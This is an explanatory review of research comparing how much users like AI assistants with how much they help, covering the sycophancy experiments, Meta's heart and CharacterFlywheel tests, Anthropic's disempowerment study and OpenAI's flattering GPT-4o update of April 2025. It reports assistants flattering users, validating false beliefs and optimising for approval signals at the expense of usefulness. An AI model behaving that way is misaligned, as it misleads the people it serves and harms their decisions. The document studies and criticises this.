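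Google tested a chatbot of this kind with 98 real patients. The chatbot took each patient's medical history up to five days before their appointment at a Boston clinic and gave them a list of possible diagnoses. The list matched the diagnosis eventually confirmed in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

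The study, which Google's parent company funded, took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it can't show that the gap has closed. The match with the confirmed diagnosis also measures the accuracy of the chatbot's list, not what the patients concluded from it. In the Oxford trial, about two-thirds of GPT-4o's conversations mentioned a relevant condition, but most participants still didn't identify the right one.

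## Experiments that compare how much people like an assistant with how much it helps them

Several experiments give people different versions of an assistant, ask how much they liked it, and separately measure how much it helped them. A contractor hired to rate responses may praise a letter that later fails a tenant because the contractor knows too little about her case. The tenant knows what she wanted and took part in the whole conversation, but she can still like an assistant that serves her badly, perhaps because it was quick or pleasant, or because the harm comes later.

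### Better documents from a less popular interface

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, studied 297 people in the United States who each wrote two workplace documents with GPT-5.3: a proposal on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week, and advice to a consulting client on hybrid work. Everyone had a chat window next to an editable document. For the first document only, the researchers, who work at Microsoft, gave 153 of the writers two extra panels. The first panel appeared after the writer's first request and contained questions about who would read the document, what it should convey and what effect it should have on the reader. The second contained suggested lines of analysis, a structure and points to consider. The model wrote a draft only after these two steps.

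The panels serve the same purpose as the clarifying question in the deposit example, but they require much more from the user. Before seeing any text, the tenant would have to decide whether to remind her landlord or warn him.

| First document | With panels | Without panels |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the text (1 to 4) | 2.99 | 2.90 |
| Helpfulness of the AI (1 to 5) | 4.40 | 4.77 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 4.09 |
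| Mental load (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Minutes spent | 27.8 | 16.4 |
| Could name the topic three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% |

The panels raised quality by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a text written with the panels scores higher than one written without them about 58% of the time. After adjustment for the writers' backgrounds, the panels lowered the helpfulness rating by 0.34 points (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.51). The width of that interval suggests this is a little under half a standard deviation, so the helpfulness rating probably fell by more than quality rose.

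The quality scores are themselves ratings. GPT-5.4 scored all 594 texts on seven criteria, after the researchers had removed the formatting because headings had influenced an earlier round of scores. Human raters also scored 107 of the texts, with two raters for each text. Their scores correlated with GPT-5.4's at 0.66 and gave the panels a larger advantage, 0.44 points on the same four-point scale. Some of that advantage may come from the formatting, which the human raters could see. But the biggest difference they reported, 1.2 points, was in how feasible the proposals were, and headings seem unlikely to explain all of that. Outside readers who saw only the finished text noticed an improvement, while the people who had used the panels rated the AI as less helpful.

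The writers may have been right to call the panels less helpful if they valued their time, since the panels took them more than eleven minutes for a gain that GPT-5.4 scored at a tenth of a point. A formula like PARADISE, which subtracts penalties for things like time from a measure of success, could also rate the panels as less helpful. The writers also had nothing to compare with, since each of them used only one version for the first document and didn't see how it scored.

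The low ratings are harder to defend once the second document is included. Neither group had the panels for it, and both took just under eleven minutes. Writers who had used the panels before still produced better texts, by 0.21 standard deviations. They also gave the model clearer goals and divided the task into more steps, and their prompts scored 14.4 out of 39, compared with 11.1 for the other group. The researchers asked about helpfulness only after the first document, so we don't know whether these writers would have rated the panels higher after the second.

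The evidence on memory is weaker. Only 159 people answered the follow-up survey, about half of those who could have. The survey asked them to name the topics of their two documents, and the researchers accepted the topics in either order. In the adjusted analysis, the odds of naming the first topic were five times as high for people who had used the panels, but the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 21. When the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, the ratio fell to 3.2. They had not preregistered the study, which means they had not publicly committed to an analysis in advance. That matters most for results close to the threshold of significance, and the p-values for recall were 0.026 for the first document and 0.046 for the second.

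### Advice that takes the user's side

An assistant can also please people by telling them they are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with 2,405 people. Their 2025 preprint of the same title details two experiments with 1,604 people.

In the first experiment, 804 people read about one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The top comment on each dispute had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants imagined themselves as the poster. Half then read GPT-4o's supportive answer, and the other half read an answer that GPT-4o had rewritten to argue, in the same style, that the poster was at fault.

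In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterwards, participants in both experiments rated how right they had been, the quality of the AI's response, their trust in it, and how likely they were to use it again for similar questions. They also rated how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change certain things about themselves. The researchers averaged these three answers to measure willingness to repair the relationship.

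| Effect of the agreeable version, in points | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right (1 to 7) | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair (1 to 7) | -1.34 | -0.49 |
| Quality of the response (1 to 7) | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's ability (0 to 7) | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's morals (0 to 7) | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again (1 to 7) | +0.83 | +0.61 |

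The agreeable version lowered willingness to repair by 28% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in people's own disputes, compared with the critical version. Its quality ratings were 9% higher in both experiments. The experiment with imagined disputes is especially relevant because it measured how people rated a single response and how that response changed their minds.

Users mostly didn't notice the flattery, so they could not easily have corrected their ratings for it. They described the two kinds of chatbot as objective at about the same rate, HealthDay (2026) reported. This may be partly because the replies seldom said outright that the user was right. They used measured language, such as calling someone's actions "unconventional" but well meant. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person in the dispute less often. According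 to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, neither a more machine-like tone nor a label identifying the reply as AI-generated removed the effect on people's judgment.

These experiments measured participants' willingness to apologise but did not check whether they later apologised. It is also debatable whether apologising would have been the better outcome. It may have been in the imagined disputes, because the forum had blamed the poster. In the live conversations, nobody had judged who was at fault. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving someone out of an event, and the critical chatbot treated every user as being in the wrong. Some of its users may have become willing to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. The live experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can change people's view of a dispute and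 be liked for it, but weaker evidence that the agreeable chatbot left them worse off.

Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, objects that the experiments compare people who used an agreeable chatbot with people who used one that condemned them, not with what they would have done without one. Most would presumably have talked to a partner or a friend, who might have taken their side just as readily. This is a strong objection to the claim that chatbots harm people's relationships. It matters less for whether users' ratings identify the better of two chatbots, which only requires comparing the chatbots with each other. But both chatbots were extreme. If the live experiment had included a third one that listened to the story and then raised the other person's side, users might have liked it as much as the agreeable one.

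### Enjoying a conversation and feeling that one has learned

Hall and Hart included an ordinary chatbot in a similar experiment, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. PRISM Agenda's *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026) summarizes it, but this is a post on a Korean blog that uses AI to help write its articles, so the finer details may be unreliable. The 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that affirmed their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model without special instructions.

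People who talked to the affirming chatbot found it more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth.

Hall and Hart measured whether people felt they had learned, but did not test what they had learned or whether they made better decisions about their relationships. The longer messages record behaviour rather than opinion, but they are hard to interpret. People may write more because they are thinking harder, or because someone has contradicted them and they want to defend themselves.

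A feeling of learning is an unreliable guide to actual learning. Kewenig and colleagues cite classroom research in which students learned more from lessons that made them work actively, but felt that they had learned less. They also cite research in which a fluent lecturer made students feel they had learned more without improving their performance. In Hall and Hart's experiment, participants felt they had learned more with the more demanding chatbot. This is the reverse of the classroom pattern, so the feeling may reflect actual learning. Testing whether participants could, for example, state their partner's point of view afterwards would have helped to settle this.

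The ordinary chatbot was about as appealing and enjoyable as the affirming one, and people's messages to it showed similarly little depth. Cheng and colleagues also found that commercial models endorsed users' actions about as often as their deliberately agreeable chatbot did. These results suggest that the agreeable chatbots in these experiments resemble ordinary ones, though the critical chatbots are still artificial extremes. One plausible cause of this agreeableness is training on users' approval, which OpenAI named as a factor when it withdrew a flattering update of GPT-4o in 2025.

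### Working with an assistant and then without it

Researchers can measure learning more directly by taking the assistant away. Bastani and colleagues did this with high school mathematics students in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Kewenig and colleagues summarise this trial and two other large field studies, in which AI help tended to raise students' performance while they had it, on homework for instance, and to lower it once they had to work alone, as in a closed-book exam. In the mathematics trial, guardrails that structured how students used the assistant undid the harm.

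A student who presses thumbs up after finishing her homework doesn't yet know her exam result. Even a perfect measure of whether the conversation achieved its immediate goal would favour the assistant that solves the problem for her. The summary compares performance with and without help but doesn't show which version of the assistant students preferred, so it supports only part of the argument that people like what harms their learning.

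The wider evidence on learning is mixed. One study at a large American university compared courses where students could readily use ChatGPT with courses where they could not. It found no significant effect on grades and no difference in how well students thought they understood the material. Kewenig and colleagues warn that publication bias and wide differences in method make it too early to draw an overall conclusion.

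### Cases where the better-liked or easier assistant helped more

Making a task easier does not always reduce learning. In another experiment that Kewenig and colleagues describe, people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They put in less effort during practice but later wrote better letters without help, and even did better than people who had received personal feedback from human editors. This is probably because the examples showed them what a good letter looks like, whereas a student who copies the answer to an equation may learn nothing about solving the next one. A tenant could similarly learn from reading a well-argued letter to her landlord, even if she wrote none of it.

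Extra work does not always make people feel worse about the assistant, either. *Productive vs. Reflective* (Xu et al., 2025) compared an AI that asked designers questions with one that produced material for them to review. Designers who answered questions spent more time on the task but felt more confident in the process than those who reviewed material. They also came up with more practical solutions than designers who had no AI. Because that last comparison is with having no AI, the experiment doesn't quite show that the version people felt better about gave better results than the other version. It does suggest that the Microsoft panels were unpopular for reasons other than asking questions first. Some writers complained about having to specify everything at once in a short time, and one wanted to refine earlier choices.

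Helpfulness ratings and results agree most clearly in the programming and HALIE experiments. The model that users rated most helpful also gave the best results among GPT-3.5 and the two CodeLlama models in programming, and among the four models in each of HALIE's summary and crossword tasks. If ratings were unrelated to results, this would happen in all three tasks about one time in 48 (1/3 × 1/4 × 1/4). That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because TextDavinci came first in both HALIE tasks and nobody chose the three tasks in advance as a test.

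Below first place, the ratings predicted results less well. In both programming and crosswords, the model with the second-best rating gave the worst results. For summaries, ratings and results matched more closely, and the rank correlation between users' helpfulness ratings and how little they had to edit was 0.8. Users could see every sentence they had to correct in a summary, but a crossword solver who trusted a fluent wrong answer might not find out until much later, if at all.

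For some goals, the outcome is how a person feels. Tappin describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the two groups that had a conversation, and did not fall in the other two. If someone wants to feel less lonely this evening, her own report at the end of the conversation is close to the best measure. It is a weaker measure of whether she will be lonely next month, because by then time with a chatbot may have replaced time with friends.

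Tappin also describes a four-week trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment. It reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with being on a waiting list. But waiting may itself make symptoms worse, so the measured benefit could be too large. Neither experiment compared a better-liked chatbot with a less-liked one, but both are evidence against the assumption that comfort from a chatbot must harm the user.

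### How often liking and benefit diverge

The experiments that found a gap between how much people like an assistant and how much it helps them tested situations where a gap was likely. Kewenig and colleagues tested an interface that adds work before it gives the writer anything. Cheng and colleagues picked disputes in which GPT-4o contradicted the human verdict. Hall and Hart built one chatbot to contradict people about their own relationships. These are sensible ways to test whether liking and benefit can differ, but they can't show how often that happens.

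The designs also differ in what they hold constant. In the writing experiment and in Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, both groups used the same underlying model, and only the interface or the instructions changed. The programming and HALIE experiments compared different models, some much more capable than others. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that every assistant has some competence c, which makes it both more useful and more popular, and some flattery f, which makes it more popular but less useful:

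liking = c + f

benefit = c - f

If c and f vary independently across assistants, with standard deviations σ_c and σ_f, then the correlation between liking and benefit is

(σ_c² - σ_f²)/(σ_c² + σ_f²)

The correlation is -1 in an experiment that varies only flattery (σ_c = 0) and 1 in an experiment that varies only competence. If competence varies twice as much as flattery, the correlation is (4 - 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. If the two vary equally, it is zero, and if flattery varies twice as much, it is -0.6. Random differences between users would bring the nonzero correlations closer to zero. The results of both groups of experiments can therefore be correct for the same users.

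The calculation also suggests that the gap should matter more when assistants are similar in competence. A narrow range of competence only weakens the positive correlation between how much users like an assistant and how much it helps them, but differences in flattery can make that correlation negative. These experiments resemble a company's choice between two versions of one model that have the same knowledge but a different manner. Users could prefer the less helpful version even if their liking reliably separates a strong model from a weak one.

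How often this happens also depends on what people ask about. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models on 2,000 forum disputes where the crowd had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. So the four disputes in their experiment were not rare exceptions among such disputes. But these disputes are probably a small part of what people bring to an assistant. Kewenig and colleagues cite a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use, though some of the practical guidance may have concerned personal conflicts.

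A small share of conversations can still include important ones. PRISM Agenda reports a South Korean survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month. In the survey, 44.1% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of that group (about 8% of everyone surveyed) said they had followed its advice in a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey didn't measure whether those decisions turned out well, so it shows how many people might be affected but not how many were harmed.

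To estimate how often liking and benefit diverge, researchers would have to draw requests at random from ordinary use, assign different assistants at random, and record both the user's rating and the outcome of the conversation. Recording the outcome is the hardest step because participants drop out and some outcomes take a long time. Kewenig and colleagues lost about half of their participants after only three days, despite offering twenty £30 prizes for returning, and a tenant who asks an assistant about her deposit may wait months to find out whether she will get it back.

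## Ratings, logs and A/B tests in deployed products

A company with a deployed assistant can already do much of this. It has requests from ordinary use and ratings of individual replies from some users, and it can run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions. It usually can't record what happens after the user closes the window. The company may know that the tenant gave her letter a thumbs up and returned on Thursday, but not how the landlord replied.

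### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

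OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI considers this data useful because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

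A hypothetical example shows how a modest change in the mix could do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 1.0 and an agreeable one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0 and 1.0. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the frank reply scores 0.80 overall and the agreeable one 0.68. At 30%, the scores are 0.70 and 0.72, so training favours the agreeable reply.

OpenAI blames the thumbs data only in part. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and added fresher training data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI published no measurements of how much each change contributed.

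Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model without live users, generally looked good. A small A/B test also suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not flag sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company gave the A/B test more weight than the testers' concerns.

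So the A/B tests were at fault as well as the single-response ratings. Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, so any reliable difference in their behaviour comes from the model, but it doesn't make that behaviour a good measure of benefit. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The ratings and preferences are largely the same kind of judgment that had gone into training, so they were poorly suited to revealing its side effects. Usage patterns are a different kind of evidence, but they didn't lead OpenAI to stop the release either.

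OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is sensible, but the test being short can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full release. By then far more people were using the model, and OpenAI was looking at more than whether they liked it on average.

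OpenAI has since said that it will treat personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers. The testers were right to be uneasy this time, but nobody has published how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. Without that figure, it's hard to say how much weight to give their impressions.

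### Who presses the buttons

Very few replies get a rating. Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of its messages get one. The hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so a company that uses them learns mostly about those uses.

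The share of positive ratings also depends on which users rate. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied and 1% of them press thumbs up, while 5% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs down. Then 64% of the ratings are positive. If the satisfied users become twice as likely to press, the figure rises to 78% without any change in the assistant. An A/B test removes this problem if equally satisfied users are as likely to rate one version as the other, but changing the model can also change how likely they are to rate.

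The timing of ratings also matters. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that users of the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger often gave no thumbs up to an early clarifying question but did give one to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained to predict thumbs up therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. In the deposit example, the tenant would give the thumbs up to the finished letter, even if an earlier question about damage had made the letter good.

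Users also tended to rate replies at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night, which again rewards flattery. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed so much between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, that a model could predict ratings partly by identifying the activity, without judging the reply. Because of these biases, Nie and colleagues used predicted ratings only to help choose training examples, and did not train the model to maximise them directly.

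A thumbs up also comes without a rejected alternative, so it's hard to tell whether the user liked this reply or was already pleased with the conversation. To test how much the missing alternative matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of pairwise preferences, discarded one response from each pair and labelled the other as good or bad. A reward model trained on these separate labels was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between paired responses than one trained on the full pairs. The larger difficulty with real products is users who never press anything, and the test leaves them out because every pair in the set already had a label.

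### Live tests at Chai and Meta

The most direct way to check an offline score is to release the higher-scoring model and see whether people use it more. An early example is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), which studied Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters. It compared three reward models with no reward model over 30 days, assigning each to a separate group of new users. The reward models predicted user behaviour rather than ratings. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether they would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether they would do both.

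By day 30, all three had raised retention, the share of users still active, by 12.1%, 24.7% and 30.3% respectively, give or take about 4.5 points each. Chai also collected star ratings, but these clustered near the top of the scale, with very few one-star ratings, which makes them less informative for telling replies apart.

Retention is only a proxy, and a later paper about the same app, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), says that retention may not match what developers care about. The paper adds a second metric, the average time each visiting user spends chatting, but this also measures engagement.

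Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They used it to score replies from ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in the rate of hearts when that version went live. The correlation was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.99, so the relation is strong even at the lower end.

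However, the score and the live result both concern hearts on single replies. The correlation shows that Meta can predict how often people will press the heart, but not that hearts predict whether people got what they wanted. Han and colleagues note that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

They next trained two models partly to earn hearts, giving the heart score a moderate weight in one and a larger weight in the other. They tested both against a model trained without the heart score. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

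| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts, live | Annotator-based helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Larger | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Both versions favoured offline also won in the live test, in the predicted order. But at a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts. The confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from about 1% to 19%, and is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one person may have sent many of them. The 28% gain is much more certain.

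The helpfulness score comes from a different reward model, trained on expert annotators' choices between single responses, and it fell as hearts rose. If the score follows the Bradley-Terry formula, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would choose a typical reply from the version optimized most for hearts over one from the original about 44% of the time. Annotators' predicted preferences and users' hearts therefore ranked the three models in opposite orders, and neither measure shows which model was more useful.

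Some of the hearts seem to have been misleading, because people often gave one to close a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The trained models learned to say goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. One model answered a user's greeting by thanking them for the chat and wishing them a wonderful day. A rater who saw that exchange would probably have marked the reply down, so the single-response rating may have been the better guide here.

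Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention. Among new users, giving hearts to an extra 10% of messages on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. But an extra 10% is about a hundred times the average rate of hearts. If the association were causal and held at much lower rates, a rise in hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages would increase the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. Users who give many hearts may also be those who would have returned anyway.

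### Fifteen versions of a character chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* allows a better comparison, because Meta tested a long series of models both offline and live. Before the public launch in July 2024, annotators chatted with the characters and, at every turn, chose between a reply from the new version and one from the previous version. The conversation then continued from one of the two replies, picked at random. For versions 2, 3 and 4, Meta also ran small live tests.

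Annotators preferred these three versions to their predecessors 51.3%, 50.4% and 50.2% of the time. In the live tests, use per active user rose by 3.2%, 2.6% and 2.1%. Annotators preferred the new version and use rose in all three cases, and the order of the three versions was the same on both measures. This is one of the few direct comparisons between human ratings of single replies and live use, and it supports the ratings. The evidence is weak, though, because 50.2% is almost an even split, the margins of error on the live results are about as large as the results, and the order of only three versions can easily match by chance.

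After the launch, Meta used reward models instead of annotators for these comparisons. The reward models were trained mainly on annotators' choices, and the predicted win rate is how often they scored the new model's reply above the old one's. Meta calculated this rate on conversations from the public and on internal conversations between the characters and contractors or staff. It then ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version. Breadth is roughly how regularly people used the product during the week, and depth is how much active users used it.

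| Version | Predicted win rate, public conversations | Predicted win rate, internal conversations | Breadth, live | Depth, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | no clear change |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | no clear change | -2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
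| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | no clear change | +5.0% |

The reward model favoured all eight new versions on public conversations. In live tests, five clearly won on breadth and five on depth, including four that clearly won on both. Version 12, which had the highest predicted win rate, clearly lost on depth.

Nie and colleagues attribute version 12's results to overfitting. Training had pushed it towards replies that the reward model scored highly but that were rare in the reward model's training data, which made the scores unreliable. This is an example of the harmful form of Goodhart's law in live data. Among the other seven versions, the predicted win rate has a rank correlation of 0.93 with breadth and 0.64 with depth. Including version 12 lowers these correlations to below 0.5 and about 0.1. Excluding it is fair only if developers could have known beforehand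 that it was different. They did have a warning, since the predicted win rate on internal conversations had dropped to 43.7%.

The researchers now try to keep predicted win rates below 65%. Their results give little support for that rule, because versions 11 and 14 exceeded the limit and were among the most successful. A wide gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, although version 14 did well with a gap of nearly 11 points. A single failure is also not enough to establish how wide a gap is too wide.

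Two features of the comparison also make agreement between the ratings and the live tests more likely. First, annotators judged which reply was more engaging, and the live tests measured engagement, so the ratings closely matched the outcome being measured. The match is weaker when a contractor rates whether a letter is helpful and the outcome is whether the tenant gets her deposit back. Second, Meta ran live tests only on models that had passed its offline checks, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the rejected models users would have liked better.

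Some of the live gains may have come from new features instead of better replies. Version 9 introduced image generation, which Nie and colleagues credit for that version's 1.7% gain in breadth. The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on ratings up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in later live chats only 50 to 51% of the time, which is about chance. Meta had to keep collecting new ratings to keep its offline score useful.

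### Conversations that users liked and might regret

Engagement can't show whether a conversation left someone worse off. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for signs of this in the text of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They searched for three patterns that they call disempowerment potential. Claude might encourage false beliefs, for example by confirming that the user is under surveillance. The user might leave moral judgments to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person, or hand over personal decisions and actions, for example by sending romantic messages that Claude had scripted word for word.

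Language models read the conversations, which protected users' privacy. One model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A second, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one point of a human's, but this is a lenient test on such a short scale. The first model kept nearly 90% of the moderate and severe cases, so the counts are probably a little low.

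Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, encouragement of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development.

Sharma and colleagues examined how users rated such conversations, using more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which a user had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three patterns, the share of thumbs up was higher in the moderate and severe cases than in rated conversations overall, and this held across subjects. According to the researchers, users were rating their own conversations as a whole. Asking users to rate a whole conversation instead of a single response would therefore not necessarily expose the problem.

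The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. In the December sample, they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had regretted their actions in 0.018%. Some users sent Claude's messages to a partner or relative, then came back and wrote "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

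The share of thumbs up for these conversations was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgments and the harm was visible in the chat, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs. This is probably because people can notice when a message has backfired, but someone who believes in a conspiracy against her doesn't know the belief is false. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them and had no regrets.

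The low ratings for regretted actions partly follow from the method, so they don't by themselves show that hindsight corrects ratings. The researchers identified these cases largely by expressions of regret in the same conversation, and people who express regret give fewer thumbs up. A user who regretted a message but never returned to the chat would not appear among these cases, and any thumbs up she had given would still count in favour of the reply.

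The link between the three patterns and higher ratings is also only a correlation. Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who want firm answers may rate any reply generously. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on agreeable chatbots are stronger evidence on that point because they assigned the chatbot at random. The Anthropic study found that the pattern also occurs in ordinary use, where nobody had instructed the assistant to be agreeable.

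Another test measured whether training would reinforce these patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit them, and a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness picked the best reply to each prompt. These replies were about as likely to show the patterns as replies picked without the reward model. This kind of reward model, at least, doesn't seem to make the problem much worse, but it doesn't remove it either.

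Over the year, the patterns became more common among rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues offer several explanations, including a change in which conversations get rated. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people have reason to press thumbs down for one, so personal conversations could make up a growing share of the ratings even if people weren't having them more often. A company that tracks its thumbs data from year to year could easily mistake a change in who rates for a change in the assistant.

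### What follow-up messages reveal

Far more people write another message than press a rating button, and that message often contains a judgment of the reply. The tenant may thank the assistant, rephrase her request or point out that the landlord's name is wrong. Third-party raters benefit from seeing the next message, as the Alexa annotators did when they used it to judge each reply.

In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues examined such messages in two public collections of real conversations. They used a language model to split the conversations by topic and kept 66,371 pieces about programming. Four researchers and four graduate students then classified a sample of 378 pieces with more than one turn. Users asked for bug fixes, challenged answers, clarified what they wanted and made polite remarks. Satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer,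 and the later messages were increasingly about correcting errors.

That finding fits the idea that extra turns are a drawback, but it doesn't show that long conversations make people unhappy. Hard problems take longer and go wrong more often, and a programmer whose code works has no reason to continue. The finding also shows why a follow-up message is hard to interpret without knowing the task. Meta's character chatbot team treats a message sent within ten minutes as a sign that the user liked the last reply, but in a programming conversation it may mean that the code crashed. At Chai, a reward model that predicted whether users would ask for a new reply raised retention about twice as much as one that predicted whether they would continue, perhaps because asking for a new reply is a clearer signal.

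Even a message that reads like a correction may not be one. Suppose one reply in ten is bad and users correct half of the bad ones. After 10% of good replies, the user changes her mind or remembers a detail and writes something that looks like a correction. Then only 36% of apparent corrections follow a bad reply (0.05 out of 0.14). When the tenant mentions the broken blind for the first time in her third message, a program that searches for corrections might count it against the letter. Thanks are no more reliable, since she would also thank the assistant for a letter with the wrong legal deadline.

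Users most often don't reply to the assistant's answer, and this is also the hardest reaction to interpret. Of the 66,371 programming pieces, 46,864 (71%) consisted of a single request and a single reply. Splitting conversations by topic will have created some of these, but many users evidently asked one thing and left. They may have found that the code worked, found that it failed and tried another assistant, or never run it.

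Logs are more likely to show whether an answer worked when the user is programming, because a user whose code fails often pastes the error message into the chat. When the assistant helps a tenant write a letter asking her landlord for money, the landlord replies by post. If he refuses to pay, she may go to a lawyer or give up without telling the assistant. The log then ends with the finished letter and a thank-you, just as it would if he had paid.

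## What users say they want and what they choose

A company can observe what the tenant does, such as thanking the assistant at the end of a log, but it can also ask her what she wants from an assistant. Economists call her answer a stated preference, and they call a preference inferred from her choices a revealed preference. If she spends $20 on a template letter when she could have bought a call with a housing adviser for the same price, they infer that she prefers the template. The American economist Paul Samuelson developed the revealed preference approach in the 1930s and 1940s so that economists could study demand without measuring satisfaction.

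What users say they want often differs from what they choose. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies this distinction to language models, stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, while choices involve constraints and trade-offs. The tenant may say she wants accurate advice and then choose the letter with the wrong deadline because it sounds more certain. A response can also match both what a user says she wants and what she chooses without benefiting her. Even if the tenant asked for a confident letter and chose one, she could still lose her deposit.

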